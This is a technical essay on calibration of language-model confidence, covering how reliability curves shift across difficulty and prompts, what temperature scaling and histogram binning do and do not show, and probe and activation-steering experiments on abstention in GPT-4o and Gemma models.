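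To stay calibrated on harder questions, a model must lower its confidence by as much as its accuracy falls. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, on four benchmarks. Accuracy ranged from 7 to 94 percent across the 16 combinations. A model whose average confidence stayed at 80 percent would be underconfident by 14 points at the highest accuracy and overconfident by 73 at the lowest. As noted earlier, models tend to be most overconfident on hard questions, so a curve from one level of difficulty is poor evidence about calibration at another.

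A score can also become less useful when the model answers in a different way. In four models that Kumaran tested without reasoning, temperature-scaled option probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did. With reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of the seven combinations that allowed a comparison. A reasoning model has usually settled on one option before it writes its answer, so the probability of the final answer token is nearly always close to 1.

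Changing the prompt can change the answers as well as the scores. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, then repeated them with a fifth option for declining to answer and an instruction to be careful. The model's original choice was still the likeliest of the four answers on only 82 percent of the questions, so a new reliability diagram would include different answers for the other 18 percent.

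Some findings hold across prompts. In Kumaran's study, a model's stated confidence predicted whether it would later withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, with both a cautious and a neutral prompt. But this finding concerns the order of the scores, which may stay the same even when a change moves every score away from the diagonal.

A researcher can estimate in advance how well a curve will hold in a new setting. With ten subjects, the researcher fits any probe or correction on nine, measures the signed gap on the tenth, and repeats until each subject has been held out once. If the ten gaps range from −0.05 to +0.15, a gap of +0.10 on an eleventh subject would not be surprising. This works only if the new subject is no more unusual than the ten. A sample of 100 marked answers from the new setting is a safer check, and is enough to reveal a signed gap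 of 0.20. Without either test, the curve is evidence only about the model, the prompt and the mix of questions that produced it.

### Corrections that come from outside the model

Recalibration can bring a curve to the diagonal without the model knowing anything about its own reliability. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a temperature to GPT-4o's option probabilities on 1,000 separate questions and got 4.1, with an ECE of 0.046. If only two options are in contention, that temperature turns a probability of 0.98 into 0.72. The researchers derived the temperature from answers they had marked, and GPT-4o neither contains it nor applies it when answering.

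More flexible corrections can even repair a score that ranks answers backwards. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 to answers that are right 30 percent of the time and 0.2 to answers that are right 80 percent of the time. Histogram binning replaces these scores with 0.3 and 0.8, which puts the curve on the diagonal. The new values come from the researcher's measurement of how often each group is right. The model's scores only divide the answers into the two groups, and a constant score wouldn't divide them at all.

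Kumaran and colleagues present some evidence that recalibrated scores are closer to something the model uses. GPT-4o's temperature-scaled confidence explained more of the variation in its decisions to abstain than its raw confidence (R² of 0.153 versus 0.063). They suggest that calibration gives a better reading of the model's internal confidence. A simpler explanation may be that raw probabilities crowd together near 1, and dividing the logits by 4.1 spreads them out, which makes the differences easier for a regression to use.

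A recalibrated curve shows that someone with graded answers can turn the model's scores into usable probabilities. Their usefulness depends on the resolution that remains after the correction. If one temperature works across many subjects, most of the information was already in the model's own probabilities, whereas more of it came from the graded answers if every subject needs its own correction. A researcher needs the raw curve to claim that the model's own estimates are accurate.

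### Reading a quantity and showing that the model uses it

An internal score can predict a model's behaviour without helping to cause it, because a probe may find a lot of information in the activations that later layers don't use.

In one of Kumaran's experiments, Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, answered 2,000 factual multiple-choice questions. It was then shown each of its answers again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran trained two probes on activations from just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining. The probe that predicted whether the answer was right reached an AUROC of about 0.66, while the one that predicted whether the model would later abstain reached 0.94.

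The two probes also used almost perpendicular directions in the activations, with a cosine of −0.01. This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it may seem, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always almost perpendicular. But the gap between 0.66 and 0.94 is large. Even a perfectly calibrated correctness probe would not explain most of the model's decisions to abstain.

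Stated confidence also predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and format. This alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. If a model abstained whenever its stated confidence was below 50 percent, stated confidence would predict abstention perfectly, however poorly it predicted correctness.

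For the models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that option probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He interprets this remainder as readiness to commit to an answer. Random variation that affects both the stated confidence and the decision to abstain could also explain the result, since it would predict abstention but be unrelated to correctness.

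Kumaran, Daw and their co-authors also changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B to test whether its decisions would change. They took 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was weak, all answered correctly. They computed the difference between the two sets' average activations, then added it to or subtracted it from the activations on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 28.2 percent of these questions without any change, 66.5 percent with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0 percent with the strongest push towards high confidence.

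This is good evidence that the direction affects abstention, but weaker evidence that it represents confidence in being right. The researchers selected the questions partly by the probability of the abstain option, so the direction may include a plain tendency to choose that option. In the same model, activations just before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

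They also estimated that 67 percent of the effect passed through a shift in probability from the abstain option to the real options. But the model abstains whenever the abstain option has the highest probability, so this shift is almost the same as the outcome, measured on a finer scale.

Kumaran's later experiment on Gemma 4 avoids part of this problem. He built the direction from the model's activations for answers with high and low stated confidence, using only activations from before any mention of abstaining. He then removed the component that the direction shared with option probabilities. Pushing the model towards low confidence along this direction still made it abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

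The experiment proposed earlier, which shifts activations along a correctness probe's direction and measures the model's stated confidence, could also record whether the model abstains or checks its work. The shift should be no larger than the differences that occur naturally between questions, since a large shift can change behaviour in ways that ordinary variation never does. Shifts of the same size in random directions would show how much any disturbance matters. Removing the direction altogether would test whether the behaviour depends on it.

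Even without an intervention, a good reliability diagram for a probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness and that a simple classifier can extract it. That is enough for someone who wants to flag doubtful answers, provided the probe works on the questions at hand. Neither plot shows whether the model uses that information when it decides to answer.
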